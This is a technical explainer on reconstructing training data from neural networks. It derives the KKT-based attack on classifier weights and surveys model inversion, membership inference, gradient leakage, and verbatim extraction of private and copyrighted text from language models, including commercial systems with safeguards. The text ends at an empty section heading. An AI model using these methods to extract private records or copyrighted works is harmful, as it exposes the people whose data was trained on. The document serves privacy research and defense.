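# Reconstructing training data from trained neural networks through implicit bias: demonstrations and proofs

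## Recovering training examples from a network's weights

A data reconstruction attack takes a trained model and outputs actual examples from its training data. Whether an attacker can do this with only a classifier's weights, the numbers set by training, matters to anyone who is allowed to share a model but not the data behind it. *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks* (Haim, Yehudai and colleagues, 2022) gives the case of a medical device containing a classifier trained on patient records. Anyone who can read the device's memory has the weights. Haim and colleagues carried out a reconstruction attack on small image classifiers, and other researchers have since extended it, looked for its limits and tried to prove when such attacks must succeed.

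### A network small enough to write out

A classifier is a function that sorts inputs into classes. In a neural network the weights fix that function, and training adjusts them until the outputs fit a collection of examples whose classes people already know, the training set. Most of the theory concerns the case of two classes, with labels +1 and −1, and much of it concerns networks with two layers:

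$$\Phi(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} v_j\,[\,w_j \cdot x + b_j\,]_+$$

Here $[z]_+$ is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which equals $z$ when $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. Each of the $k$ terms is a neuron, which multiplies the input by its input weights $w_j$, adds a constant $b_j$ called the bias, and applies the ReLU. If the ReLU outputs 0, the neuron is switched off for that input. The second layer adds up the neurons' outputs with weights $v_j$, and the sign of the total is the predicted class. The term "weights" also includes the biases.

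With a single number as input and two neurons, an example is

$$\Phi(x) = [2x - 1]_+ - [1 - x]_+$$

which has six weights. Let the training set be $x = 2$ with label +1 and $x = 0$ with label −1. The outputs are 3 and −1, so both signs are right. Training still goes on, because the usual measure of error, the logistic loss, depends on more than the sign. It is $\log(1 + e^{-q})$, where $q$ is the label times the output. The first example has $q = 3$ and a loss of about 0.05, the second has $q = 1$ and a loss of about 0.31. Larger values of $q$ give smaller losses, and no value gives zero.

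Gradient descent is the standard way to lower the loss. At each step it computes the gradient, which lists how fast the total loss would change with each weight, and then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. A setting called the learning rate controls how far the weights move. At a learning rate of 0.1, one step in the small network moves the first neuron's input weight from 2 to about 2.0095 and its bias from −1 to about −0.9953. Only the example at $x = 2$ causes these changes, since the first neuron is switched off at $x = 0$. Calculus shows that the input weight moves exactly $x$ times as far as the bias, which here is twice as far. Anyone who saw the two changes could therefore divide the first by the second to recover the training example.

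This is a reason to think that training data might survive in the weights, but the same arithmetic shows two obstacles to recovering it. Someone who has only the trained network can see the final weights but not the updates that produced them. And when two examples activate the same neuron, the division returns a weighted average of the two inputs, which many other pairs of inputs could also produce.

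A network usually has enough weights to hold its training data. It is overparameterized when it has more weights than the training set has numbers. The toy network has six weights for two inputs. One of the classifiers that Haim and colleagues attacked has two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons and about 4.1 million weights. Its training set was 500 small colour images of 3,072 numbers each, or about 1.5 million numbers. Such a network can fit its labels in infinitely many ways, and the attack depends heavily on which one gradient descent finds.

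### What the attacker holds and what comes out

Researchers were extracting information about training data from models well before 2022. The older attacks are easy to confuse with reconstruction from weights, partly because several of them produce images. They differ from it in what the attacker starts with and in whether the output is a training example.

Model inversion starts from a class label. In *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (2015), Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart attacked face-recognition networks for 40 people, built from a database of 400 photographs. Their attacker knows a person's name and can obtain the network's confidence that a given image shows that person. Starting from a blank image, the attacker runs gradient descent on the pixels, with the weights fixed, until the confidence is high. The researchers then asked paid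 online workers to pick the person in the resulting image out of a line-up. For the simplest of the three networks, the more skilled workers were right close to 95% of the time.

This figure is impressive, but it measures how often workers recognised a person, because the line-ups showed photographs that the researchers had kept out of training. Nobody had recovered a training photograph. The procedure works because every image in a class shows the same face. When Haim and colleagues tried it on their own classifiers, with classes such as "animals", it produced blurry or noisy composites.

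Membership inference has a much narrower goal than reconstruction. The attacker already holds a complete record, such as a patient's hospital file, and tries to determine whether it was in the training set. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, did this using only queries to the model. They trained "shadow" models on similar data, so they knew which records each had been trained on, and then trained another model to tell members from non-members by the shadow models' outputs. On classifiers of shopping habits with 10,000 training records each, the median accuracy was 94% for models from Google's commercial training service and 74% for models from Amazon's. On Texas hospital discharge data it was over 70%. Confirming that a record was in the training set can itself do harm if the model concerns a particular disease. But the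 attacker learns only one bit about a record they already have, and the attack can't be used without a candidate record.

Gradient inversion does return training examples, from richer material. In federated learning several parties, for instance hospitals, train one model together. Each keeps its data at home and sends the others only the gradients computed from it. Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, showed that a participant who receives such a gradient, and who has the shared weights anyway, can often work back to the data. The attacker invents a random input and label, computes the gradient they would produce, and adjusts them to shrink the squared distance to the real gradient:

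$$\min_{x',\,y'} \; \lVert \nabla W(x', y') - \nabla W \rVert^2$$

When the two gradients match, the invented input has become a copy of the private one, nearly pixel for pixel in tests on four image collections. With a language model, the attack recovered whole sentences with a few wrong word fragments. It works best when the gradient comes from a single example. With a batch of examples, it needs more iterations and leaves more flawed pixels. The attack is a larger-scale version of the division trick from the toy network, and it requires the gradient from a single training step.

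Extraction from generative models is the branch that has reached systems in everyday use. A language model outputs text, the same kind of data it was trained on, so an attacker can try to recover training examples by prompting it. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) trained small models on the emails of individual Enron employees and extracted two credit card numbers and a social security number. They also planted an invented social security number in 5 megabytes of financial news and recovered it from a model much smaller than that text, so a model can leak a single example even when it is too small to store the whole data set. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) attacked GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had released. They generated a large amount of text, kept 1,800 candidates that looked suspiciously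 probable, and found that over 600 were word-for-word training text. One contained a person's name, address, and phone and fax numbers.

By 2025, researchers were trying to extract whole books. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 200 books on 14 models. Most of the models had memorized little of most of the books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B reproduced the whole first Harry Potter novel almost verbatim when given its opening words. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial systems with safeguards. Their best runs on the same novel recovered 95.8% of it from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 4.0% from GPT-4.1, and most of their experiments, which covered eleven books in copyright, recovered 10% or less. Repetition in the training data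 explains some of this variation. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) examines two open models prompted with the start of a passage. They produced the true continuation about 1% of the time when the passage occurred once in the training data, and 45 to 49% of the time when it occurred ten or more times, though only 26 passages per model occurred that often.

It is not settled in law whether a model like that contains a copy of the book. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, expect that a model will count as containing a copy under copyright law only where the work is straightforward to extract in outputs. Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, had used a broader definition of memorization, under which a model has memorized an example if someone could rebuild a near-exact copy of a substantial part of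 it from the model by any means.

The wider notion can include classifiers, which cannot output images. A classifier of animals and vehicles returns one number per picture. An attacker trying to reconstruct its training pictures must solve for them using only the network's weights and architecture, without the gradient from a single training step or a candidate record to check. Haim and colleagues did this using the implicit bias of gradient descent, its tendency to reach particular solutions among the many that fit the data. This bias ties the final weights to the training examples through a set of equations. Reconstruction may also be possible for an attacker who can only query the model. Haim and colleagues point to separate attacks that copy a model's weights through queries, and the attacker could then reconstruct examples from the copy.

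### Demonstrations and proofs

Every result so far is a demonstration that an attack worked on certain models, whereas a proof would establish which models it must work on. A demonstration on some models can be weak evidence about others. Zhu and colleagues ran their attack on networks with random starting weights, and for their image tests they replaced the ReLU with a smoother function because the method needs second derivatives. Their images are therefore real evidence about those networks but rather weak evidence about a fully trained ReLU network. We can conclude even less from a failed attack. Ahmed and colleagues say they do not claim to have extracted as much as anyone could, so the 4.0% from GPT-4.1 is only a lower bound on the leakage.

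A proof covers every network that meets its conditions, including untested ones, but those conditions may exclude every network used in practice. In *Provable Privacy Attacks on Trained Shallow Neural Networks*, Smorodinsky, Vardi and Safran (2024) describe earlier attacks based on implicit bias as empirical, and complain that most of that work does not rigorously explain when or to what extent the attacks succeed. Their theorems hold for two-layer networks under further restrictions on the data. Defenders have had proofs for longer through differential privacy, which limits how much any one example can influence the trained model.

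For reconstruction from weights, the gap between demonstration and proof comes down to three questions.

The weights may not uniquely determine the training data. If two different training sets satisfy the same equations with the same weights, an attacker who has only those equations cannot tell which set the developers used, even with more computing power. The averaged inputs in the toy network are a simple example of this problem. Haim and colleagues say that nothing guarantees a unique solution to their equations, and that it is not entirely clear why their search finds real training images anyway. Outside knowledge, such as the range of possible pixel values, might rule out the wrong training sets.

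A network's weights can contain enough information to recover its training data even when the search would take too long to be practical. Carlini and colleagues estimated in *The Secret Sharer* that trying every possible credit card number on their model would take 4,100 years on one ordinary graphics processor. A search of the same model that tried the most probable digits first took a few hours. For an image classifier, the search must find thousands of pixel values for every image, and the searches of Haim and colleagues often produced noise.

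Researchers who test an attack can check its results against the training set, but an outside attacker cannot. GPT-2's creators helped to confirm which of the 1,800 candidates were genuine, and Haim and colleagues picked out their best reconstructions by comparing them with the training images. Even an exact match can mislead. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) points out that language models also reproduce verbatim text that was not in their training data, because it is predictable. It proposes measuring how probable the model makes comparable text from outside the training set, and counting a passage as extracted only if its probability is clearly higher. An outside attacker who reconstructs an image from a classifier needs a similar test, because Fredrikson and colleagues produced recognisable faces that were not photographs from the training set.

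## How training ties the weights to the examples on the margin

The attack of Haim and colleagues depends on what gradient descent does after a classifier gets every training example right. A small part of the training set then comes to determine the direction in which the weights move. The argument is easiest to follow for linear classifiers.

### The linear case

A linear classifier has one weight for each number in the input $x$, and its output is $w \cdot x$, where $w$ is the vector of weights. Suppose some $w$ gets all the labels right. Multiplying it by 10 changes no prediction, but it makes every $q_i = y_i\,w \cdot x_i$ ten times as large and so lowers the logistic loss. Gradient descent therefore drives the length of $w$ to infinity, and only its direction can converge.

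Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that it settles on the direction of the support vector machine, an older classifier that solves

$$\min_w \lVert w \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i\, w \cdot x_i \ge 1 \ \text{ for every } i.$$

The smallest value of label times output over the training set is the margin. Looking for the shortest $w$ with a margin of 1 amounts to looking for the largest margin at a fixed length. The theorem holds from any starting point and for any small enough learning rate. After $t$ steps the weights are

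$$w(t) = \hat{w} \log t + \rho(t),$$

where $\hat{w}$ is the support vector machine's solution and $\rho(t)$ is a remainder that stays bounded for almost every data set.

The reason lies in the shape of the loss. For large $q$ the logistic loss is nearly $e^{-q}$, and a gradient step then adds to $w$ a multiple of $\sum_i e^{-q_i} y_i x_i$. An example with $q = 10$ has about 22,000 times as much influence on this sum as one with $q = 20$. As $w$ grows, the gap widens, until practically all the movement comes from the examples with the smallest $q$, the support vectors. What they add eventually swamps the starting weights, so that

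$$\hat{w} = \sum_i \alpha_i\, y_i\, x_i, \qquad \alpha_i \ge 0, \qquad \alpha_i = 0 \ \text{ unless } \ y_i\, \hat{w} \cdot x_i = 1.$$

A fully trained linear classifier is, up to scale, a weighted sum of some of its training examples. An attacker usually can't recover the examples from this sum, because it is a single vector with only as many numbers as one example. A neural network's weights give the attacker many more equations to use in recovering the examples.

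### The theorem for homogeneous networks

A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its weights by any positive number $c$ multiplies its output by $c^L$ for some fixed $L$. The two-layer ReLU networks in the previous section have $L = 2$, so doubling every weight quadruples the output. Biases in the first layer preserve homogeneity because they act as weights on an extra input that always equals 1. A bias in a later layer breaks homogeneity because its contribution to the output scales with a lower power of $c$. A skip connection, which adds a layer's input to its output, also breaks homogeneity.

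Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, and Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, together proved the theorem behind the attack. Its premises are:

1. The network is homogeneous. It must also meet a technical regularity condition, which ReLU networks do.
2. The loss is the logistic loss or the exponential loss $e^{-q}$. With more than two classes, cross-entropy works too, with a suitably changed margin.
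3. Training follows gradient flow, an idealized gradient descent with infinitely small steps.
4. At some moment the total training loss is below a threshold, which is 1 for the exponential loss and $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ for the logistic loss. A single misclassified example would cost at least that much, so at this moment the network classifies every training example correctly.

The theorem needs no assumption about the width of the network, the distribution of the data or the way the starting weights were chosen.

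Haim and colleagues, among others, give the threshold for the logistic loss as 1, which is too high. A two-layer network whose weights are all zero has a loss of 0.69 on a single example, and gradient flow never changes the weights. The error doesn't matter for their experiments, where the loss ended below $10^{-6}$.

Under these premises the loss goes to zero and the weights grow without limit. With $\theta$ for the list of all weights and $\Phi(\theta; x)$ for the output, the direction $\theta / \lVert\theta\rVert$ converges to that of a KKT point of the maximum-margin problem

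$$\min_{\theta}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i\,\Phi(\theta; x_i) \ge 1 \ \text{ for every } i.$$

This is the support vector machine's problem with a network in place of $w \cdot x$. A KKT point is one that satisfies the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, as any optimum of this problem must.

Convergence in direction means that the weights keep growing but their proportions settle. Lyu and Li had proved only that any direction to which the weights keep returning is the direction of a KKT point, so the weights could still move among several such directions forever. They gave an example of a smooth homogeneous function on which gradient flow keeps circling in this way. Ji and Telgarsky excluded such cases by requiring the network to be "definable", a condition that limits oscillation and that ReLU, convolutional and max-pooling layers all meet. They then proved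 that the path of $\theta / \lVert\theta\rVert$ has finite length, which implies that the weights converge in direction.

Lyu and Li's proof also explains how the training examples get into the weights. With the exponential loss, the velocity of the weights under gradient flow is

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = \sum_i e^{-q_i}\, y_i\, \nabla_\theta \Phi(\theta; x_i), \qquad q_i = y_i\,\Phi(\theta; x_i),$$

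a weighted sum of the network's gradients at the training examples. Lyu and Li followed the quantity $\log(1/\mathcal{L}) / \lVert\theta\rVert^L$, where $\mathcal{L}$ is the total loss. It is a smoothed version of the margin, adjusted for the length of the weights. They proved that it never falls once the loss is below the threshold, and that it rises whenever the weights change direction. But it has a ceiling, because a homogeneous network with weights of length 1 can produce only bounded outputs on the training set. The turning must therefore die down, and there must be moments when the weights point almost exactly the way they are moving. At such moments the weights themselves are nearly a weighted sum of gradients at the training examples.

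### The four KKT conditions

For the maximum-margin problem the conditions require a number $\lambda_i$ for each training example, its multiplier, such that

$$
\begin{aligned}
&\theta = \sum_{i} \lambda_i\, y_i\, \nabla_\theta \Phi(\theta; x_i) && \text{(stationarity)}\\
&y_i\,\Phi(\theta; x_i) \ge 1 \ \text{ for every } i && \text{(primal feasibility)}\\
&\lambda_i \ge 0 \ \text{ for every } i && \text{(dual feasibility)}\\
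&\lambda_i = 0 \ \text{ if } \ y_i\,\Phi(\theta; x_i) \ne 1 && \text{(complementary slackness)}
\end{aligned}
$$

Primal feasibility means that the network classifies every example correctly, with a margin (label times output) of at least 1. Stationarity means that the network's weights are a sum of gradients, one per example, each scaled by the example's label and a multiplier. Each gradient lists how strongly the output for that example responds to each weight. Dual feasibility means that no multiplier is negative, so an example can contribute only in favour of its own label. Complementary slackness limits the sum to examples whose margin is exactly 1. An example with a larger margin has a multiplier of zero, so an attack that relies on the stationarity condition alone cannot recover it.

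For a two-layer network, stationarity splits into separate equations for each neuron $j$:

$$w_j = v_j \sum_{i\,:\,j \text{ on}} \lambda_i y_i\, x_i, \qquad b_j = v_j \sum_{i\,:\,j \text{ on}} \lambda_i y_i, \qquad v_j = \sum_i \lambda_i y_i\, [\,w_j \cdot x_i + b_j\,]_+$$

The first two sums run over the examples that switch neuron $j$ on. (If a neuron's input is exactly zero, the ReLU has no derivative there, and the theorem allows any value from 0 to 1.) Each neuron therefore has its own version of the linear result, and the sums for different neurons can run over different subsets of the examples. In a network with 1,000 neurons, one example may appear in hundreds of sums, which gives an attacker many more equations constraining the examples than the single sum in a linear classifier.

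Training stops when the weights have some finite length, and the margin then has a value other than 1, which the attacker can't compute without the training examples. Stationarity and dual feasibility hold at every scale. Multiplying the weights by $c$ multiplies the gradients by $c^{L-1}$, and multiplying the $\lambda_i$ by $c^{2-L}$ restores stationarity. Primal feasibility and complementary slackness contain the number 1 and don't hold after rescaling, so Haim and colleagues left them out of their attack. Smorodinsky and colleagues instead write the margin as an unknown $m$. They point out that an attacker who knows the training settings, such as the learning rate and the number of iterations, can estimate $m$ by training similar networks.

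### One neuron, forwards and backwards

The smallest case is one neuron, $\Phi(x) = v\,[wx + b]_+$, and one training example, $x = 2$ with label +1. The maximum-margin problem is to minimize $\tfrac12(v^2 + w^2 + b^2)$ subject to $v(2w + b) \ge 1$. The only example must be on the margin, and stationarity gives

$$v = \lambda(2w + b), \qquad w = 2\lambda v, \qquad b = \lambda v.$$

Substituting the expressions for $w$ and $b$ into the equation for $v$ gives $v = 5\lambda^2 v$, so $\lambda = 1/\sqrt5 \approx 0.447$. Setting $v(2w+b)$ equal to 1 then gives $v \approx 0.669$, $w \approx 0.598$ and $b \approx 0.299$.

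An attacker knows these three weights but not the example. For an unknown $x$ with label +1, the conditions include $w = \lambda v x$ and $b = \lambda v$. Dividing the first by the second gives $x = w/b = 0.598/0.299 = 2$, and the multiplier is $\lambda = b/v = 0.447$. Multiplying all three weights by the same number leaves $w/b$ unchanged, so the attacker doesn't need to know the margin.

Without the bias, the stationarity equations alone do not determine the input $x$. The solution is then $v = w \approx 0.707$ with $\lambda = 0.5$, and the equations are $v = \lambda x w$ and $w = \lambda x v$. Both reduce to $\lambda x = 1$. An input of 2 with a multiplier of 0.5 fits, but so does 4 with 0.25, or 1 with 1. An attacker who knows that the margin is 1 can still recover the input, because the output $vwx = 0.5x$ must equal 1, which gives $x = 2$. The bias removes the need to know the margin.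 It is a weight on an input that always equals 1, which gives the attacker a fixed scale for measuring $x$.

### How slowly the weights get there

These calculations assume that training has reached its limit, which takes infinitely long. In the linear case, Soudry and colleagues found that the loss falls like $1/t$ while the error in the direction shrinks only like $1/\log t$, so halving that error requires squaring the number of steps. Lyu and Li proved that the length of the weights in a homogeneous network grows only like $(\log t)^{1/L}$. They also trained a convolutional network on images of handwritten digits. With a constant learning rate, the margin, adjusted for the length of the weights, was about 0.00018 after 10,000 passes through the data and still rising. When they raised the learning rate as the loss fell, the adjusted margin reached about 0.0012, with the loss by then below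 $10^{-800}$.

In the one-neuron network, slow convergence makes the reconstruction inaccurate. Suppose gradient flow starts at $v = 1$, $w = 1$, $b = 0$. The example at $x = 2$ moves $w$ twice as far as $b$, so $w = 1 + 2s$ and $b = s$, where $s$ grows during training, and $v$ stays equal to $\sqrt{w^2 + b^2}$. When the loss has fallen to about one millionth, the weights are $v = 2.5$, $w = 2.4$ and $b = 0.7$. The attacker, who estimates the input as $w/b$, then gets 3.4 instead of 2. The estimate reaches 2.1 only when the loss has fallen to about $10^{-525}$.

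The attacker would also have no warning, because the wrong input, with a multiplier of 0.28, satisfies the stationarity equations exactly. The error comes entirely from what remains of the starting weights after training, so its size depends heavily on them. If training starts from $v = w = 0.01$ and $b = 0$, the ratio is already 2.01 when the loss reaches one millionth.

Since no network reaches the limit, the theory needs a way to measure how close one has come. Lyu and Li use approximate KKT points. After rescaling to a margin of 1, the weights are an $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-KKT point if there are multipliers $\lambda_i \ge 0$ with

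$$\Big\lVert \theta - \sum_i \lambda_i\, y_i\, \nabla_\theta \Phi(\theta; x_i) \Big\rVert \le \varepsilon \qquad \text{and} \qquad \lambda_i\,\big(y_i\,\Phi(\theta; x_i) - 1\big) \le \delta \ \text{ for every } i.$$

$\varepsilon$ limits how far the weights may be from a weighted sum of gradients, and $\delta$ limits how much an example off the margin may contribute. *No Prior, No Leakage* (Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues, 2025) uses the same definition with the network's actual margin in place of 1. In the one-neuron example at a loss of one millionth, the true input satisfies the definition with $\varepsilon \approx 0.12$, while the rescaled weights have a total length of 0.95. A reconstruction can therefore be 70% too large even when $\varepsilon$ is moderately small.

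Lyu and Li proved that gradient flow passes through an approximate KKT point for every positive $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, but their bound on the time this takes is doubly exponential in $1/\varepsilon^2$. This is because $\log\lVert\theta\rVert$ may have to grow by an amount proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$, and $\lVert\theta\rVert$ grows only as a power of $\log t$. Real networks may reach such a point much sooner, but the result guarantees only that they pass through one at some time, and training may stop at a different time.

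### A KKT point need not be the best solution

Training a network need not find the maximum margin. For a linear model, the maximum-margin problem is convex, so every KKT point is optimal. A network's constraints are not convex, so a KKT point may not be even a local optimum, just as a curve can have zero slope at a point that is not a minimum.

Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021) showed in *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* that gradient flow converges to the direction of a global optimum for fully connected networks of any depth without ReLUs. For two-layer ReLU networks, they constructed a data set on which training from random starting weights has a positive probability of ending at a KKT point that is not even a local optimum. If every neuron in such a network receives a non-zero input from every training example, the KKT point must be a local optimum, though possibly not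 a global one.

Training can go wrong even in a network with two neurons and no biases. Suppose the examples are $(1, \tfrac14)$ and $(-1, \tfrac14)$, both with label +1. One neuron starts with input weights $(0, 1)$ and the other with $(0, -1)$, and both have output weight 1. The downward neuron is off for both examples, so its gradient is zero and it never changes. The upward neuron grows without changing direction, and it alone produces the network's output. When the network is rescaled to a margin of 1, the upward neuron's input weights approach $(0, 2)$ and its output weight approaches 2, while the other neuron's weights approach zero. The squared length of the weights in this limit is 8. Pointing one neuron at each example would achieve the same margin with a squared length of about 3.9, and even an arbitrarily small change in that direction shortens the weights while keeping the margin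 at 1.

The true examples satisfy the stationarity condition in both solutions, so the attack's equations remain valid. In the better solution each neuron points at one training example, but in the solution that training finds, the working neuron points at the average of the two examples, so an attacker can't separate them. Refael and colleagues study this ambiguity in general, by merging and splitting examples. Smorodinsky and colleagues add local optimality as an assumption in their proof of reconstruction.

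### Networks that are not homogeneous

Most networks in use have biases in every layer, skip connections or activations other than the ReLU. Ji and Telgarsky left open whether the theorem extends to them. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Cai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives a partial answer for nearly homogeneous networks.

A homogeneous network of order $M$ satisfies $\nabla_\theta \Phi \cdot \theta = M\Phi$ exactly. Cai and colleagues allow the two sides to differ by an amount that grows no faster than $\lVert\theta\rVert^{M-1}$, along with similar limits on the output and its gradient. As the weights grow, such a network comes to resemble a homogeneous one, its homogenization:

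$$\Phi_{\mathrm{H}}(\theta; x) = \lim_{r \to \infty} \frac{\Phi(r\theta; x)}{r^M}$$

Adding an output bias $a$ to the single neuron, for instance, gives $v\,[wx+b]_+ + a$. Scaling the weights by $r$ multiplies the neuron's part by $r^2$ but the output bias only by $r$, so the output bias becomes negligible relative to the neuron's part as $r$ grows.

The premise about correct classification becomes stricter, requiring that at some moment every example's label times the network's output exceed a bound on the difference between the network and its homogenization. The exact condition on the loss is slightly stronger. From then on, under gradient flow with the exponential loss, the adjusted margin rises almost steadily and the weights converge in direction. These two results apply to deep ReLU networks with biases and skip connections, including the standard image classifiers VGG and, without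 their normalization layers, ResNet and DenseNet.

The KKT conditions matter more for reconstruction, but Cai and colleagues prove them for fewer architectures than their list might suggest. They show that the limit is a KKT point of the maximum-margin problem for the homogenization, but only for continuously differentiable networks, which excludes ReLU networks. Their assumptions also imply that the homogenization has continuous derivatives. This excludes ordinary networks with the smooth activations Softplus and GELU, because homogenization turns both into the ReLU. Polynomial activations qualify. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the result for them in *Data Reconstruction*, since only the highest power of the polynomial remains in the limit.

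### Where ordinary training departs from the theorem

Haim and colleagues kept close to the premises. They allowed biases only in the first layer, computed every gradient from the whole training set, and took a million steps at a learning rate of 0.01. Even so, their networks are outside the proved cases, because the theorem covers ReLU networks only under gradient flow. Lyu and Li have a version for gradient descent with finite steps, and so do Cai and colleagues, but both require a network with second derivatives. Ordinary training departs further:

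- Developers usually compute each gradient from a small random batch of examples. Ji and Telgarsky leave this case open for deep networks.
- Training often stops long before the loss is tiny, and sometimes before the network has fitted every example. Smorodinsky and colleagues defend the premise of perfect classification on the grounds that modern networks can fit even random labels, and that privacy matters mainly for networks whose training succeeded.
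- Many developers add weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which keeps the weights from growing without limit. Soudry and colleagues note that even a linear classifier with a fixed penalty of this kind generally doesn't reach the maximum-margin solution.
- The optimizer is often not plain gradient descent. Adam and Muon, two common alternatives, have margin problems of their own.
- Normalization layers and softmax attention violate even the near-homogeneity condition of Cai and colleagues. Standard transformers, the architecture of most language models, contain both.

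Some evidence suggests that part of the behaviour persists when the premises do not hold. Ji and Telgarsky trained an unmodified DenseNet, with biases and skip connections, on small random batches of colour photographs, and the adjusted margins of the individual examples still converged. Lyu and Li saw the margin keep rising in a convolutional network with biases. Neither pair measured whether the final weights were close to a weighted sum of gradients at the training examples, the property that reconstruction requires.

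## The reconstruction attack of 2022 and what it recovered

In the one-neuron example, an attacker could recover the training input by dividing one weight by another. No such formula is known for a network with millions of weights and hundreds of training images. Haim and colleagues therefore searched for the training set by using gradient descent to minimize a quantity derived from the stationarity condition.

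### The search

The attacker has the weights $\theta$ and knows the architecture. The unknowns are $m$ candidate inputs $x_1, \dots, x_m$ and a multiplier $\lambda_i$ for each. The candidates start as random noise, and the attacker measures how far they are from explaining the weights:

$$L_{\text{stationary}} = \Big\lVert \theta - \sum_{i=1}^{m} \lambda_i\, y_i\, \nabla_\theta \Phi(\theta; x_i) \Big\rVert^2$$

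Ordinary training adjusts the weights and leaves the images alone. Here the weights stay fixed, and gradient descent adjusts the pixels and the multipliers.

The one-neuron network from the previous section, with $v = 0.669$, $w = 0.598$ and $b = 0.299$, is small enough to follow by hand. For a single candidate with label +1, the loss is

$$(v - \lambda[wx+b]_+)^2 + (w - \lambda v x)^2 + (b - \lambda v)^2.$$

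A candidate at $x = 1$ with $\lambda = 0.5$ has a loss of 0.12. Gradient descent with small steps first raises both $x$ and $\lambda$, and ends at the true input, $x = 2$, and its multiplier, $\lambda = 0.447$, where the loss is zero.

Haim and colleagues add two penalties. The first, $\sum_i \max(-\lambda_i, 0)$, discourages negative multipliers, which violate dual feasibility. The second is the prior, which for images penalizes pixel values outside the possible range. That range is −1 to 1 after they subtract the average training image from every image. The total loss weights the three terms 1, 5 and 1. An attacker who knows nothing about the data can drop the prior.

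The attacker doesn't know the margin, so the attack leaves out the two KKT conditions that contain it. As a result, the search never checks whether the network classifies a candidate correctly or whether the candidates all have the same margin. Haim and colleagues note that there are many other ways to turn the conditions into a loss, and say that this simple one worked quite well.

The attacker also doesn't know how many training examples there were, or how many belonged to each class. The attacker therefore uses at least $2n$ candidates, where $n$ is the size of the training set, and labels half of them +1 and half −1. If the training set has 450 animals and 50 vehicles, 1,000 candidates provide 500 with each label, which is enough for either class. A surplus candidate can have a multiplier of zero, or it can duplicate a training image and share its multiplier, since two copies with multipliers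 of 0.2 and 0.3 contribute as much as one copy with 0.5. So if the true training set satisfies the equations exactly, a solution with zero loss exists for any mix of classes. The attacker needs only an upper bound on $n$, although Haim and colleagues used exactly $2n$ candidates in the image experiments.

Their code departs from this scheme in two ways. One is that it replaces the penalty on negative multipliers with $\max(\lambda_{\min} - \lambda_i, 0)$ for a small positive $\lambda_{\min}$, so a candidate with a multiplier of zero also incurs a small penalty. This makes more candidates contribute to the sum, in the hope that each will converge to a training image.

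The other change smooths the derivative of the ReLU. This derivative appears in the network's gradient as a factor for each neuron, equal to 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off. The search has to find which neurons each training image switches on, but the factor is flat on both sides of its jump, so its slope can't be used to decide which way to move the pixels. Haim and colleagues replace the factor with $1/(1 + e^{-\alpha z})$, where $z$ is the neuron's input before the ReLU. With $\alpha = 100$, it rises from 0.007 to 0.993 as $z$ goes from −0.05 to 0.05. The network's outputs still use the ordinary ReLU. The smoothing makes the equations slightly wrong, so even the true training set no longer gives a loss of exactly zero.

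### Counting equations and unknowns

Haim and colleagues give an intuitive reason to expect the search to find the training images. The stationarity condition gives one equation for each of the network's $p$ weights, while the training set contains about $nd$ unknown numbers, where $d$ is the number of values in one input. If the network is overparameterized, there are therefore more equations than unknowns.

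Their main architecture has two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons and one output, written d-1000-1000-1. They trained it on 500 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, for which $d = 32 \times 32 \times 3 = 3{,}072$. The count is then:

- 3,072,000 weights and 1,000 biases in the first layer
- 1,000,000 weights in the second layer
- 1,000 weights in the output layer

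This gives 4,074,000 equations. The 500 images and their multipliers make $500 \times 3{,}073 = 1{,}536{,}500$ unknowns, so there are about 2.7 equations per unknown. But the search uses 1,000 candidates, which doubles the unknowns and leaves 1.3 equations per unknown.

*Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* (2026) still describes this count as the theoretical foundation of such attacks. In *A Law of Data Reconstruction for Random Features (and Beyond)*, Iurada, Bombari and colleagues (2025) found a threshold of the same size in a simpler model, a two-layer network with a fixed, random first layer. On 100 CIFAR-10 images, the reconstruction error fell only once the number of trained weights reached the order of $nd$.

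Counting equations and unknowns is a weak argument that the equations determine the training set uniquely. A linear system with at least as many independent equations as unknowns has at most one solution, but the stationarity equations are not linear in the unknowns and need not be independent. Shen and colleagues give an extreme example, a two-layer network without ReLUs. With 1,000 neurons and CIFAR-10 inputs, it would have 3,073,000 equations, but they depend on the training set only through the vector $\sum_i \lambda_i y_i x_i$, which has 3,072 numbers, so any other training set with the same sum satisfies them all.

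The count also fails to predict which networks leak. *Which Optimizer Leaks Most?* (Habani, Refael and Lindenbaum, 2026) compared three training algorithms, each with its own version of the stationarity condition. For typical weights, the number of equations was of the same order for all three, but the paper's attacks recovered far less from networks trained with Adam than from those trained with the other two.

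Having fewer equations than unknowns doesn't rule out recovering some images, because only examples on the margin enter the equations. One of the smaller networks of Haim and colleagues has two hidden layers of 100 neurons and 317,400 weights. Each weight gives one equation, so there are about a fifth as many equations as unknowns in its 500 training images. If no more than 103 of those images were on the margin, the equations would outnumber the unknowns that appear in them.

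### Twenty points on a circle

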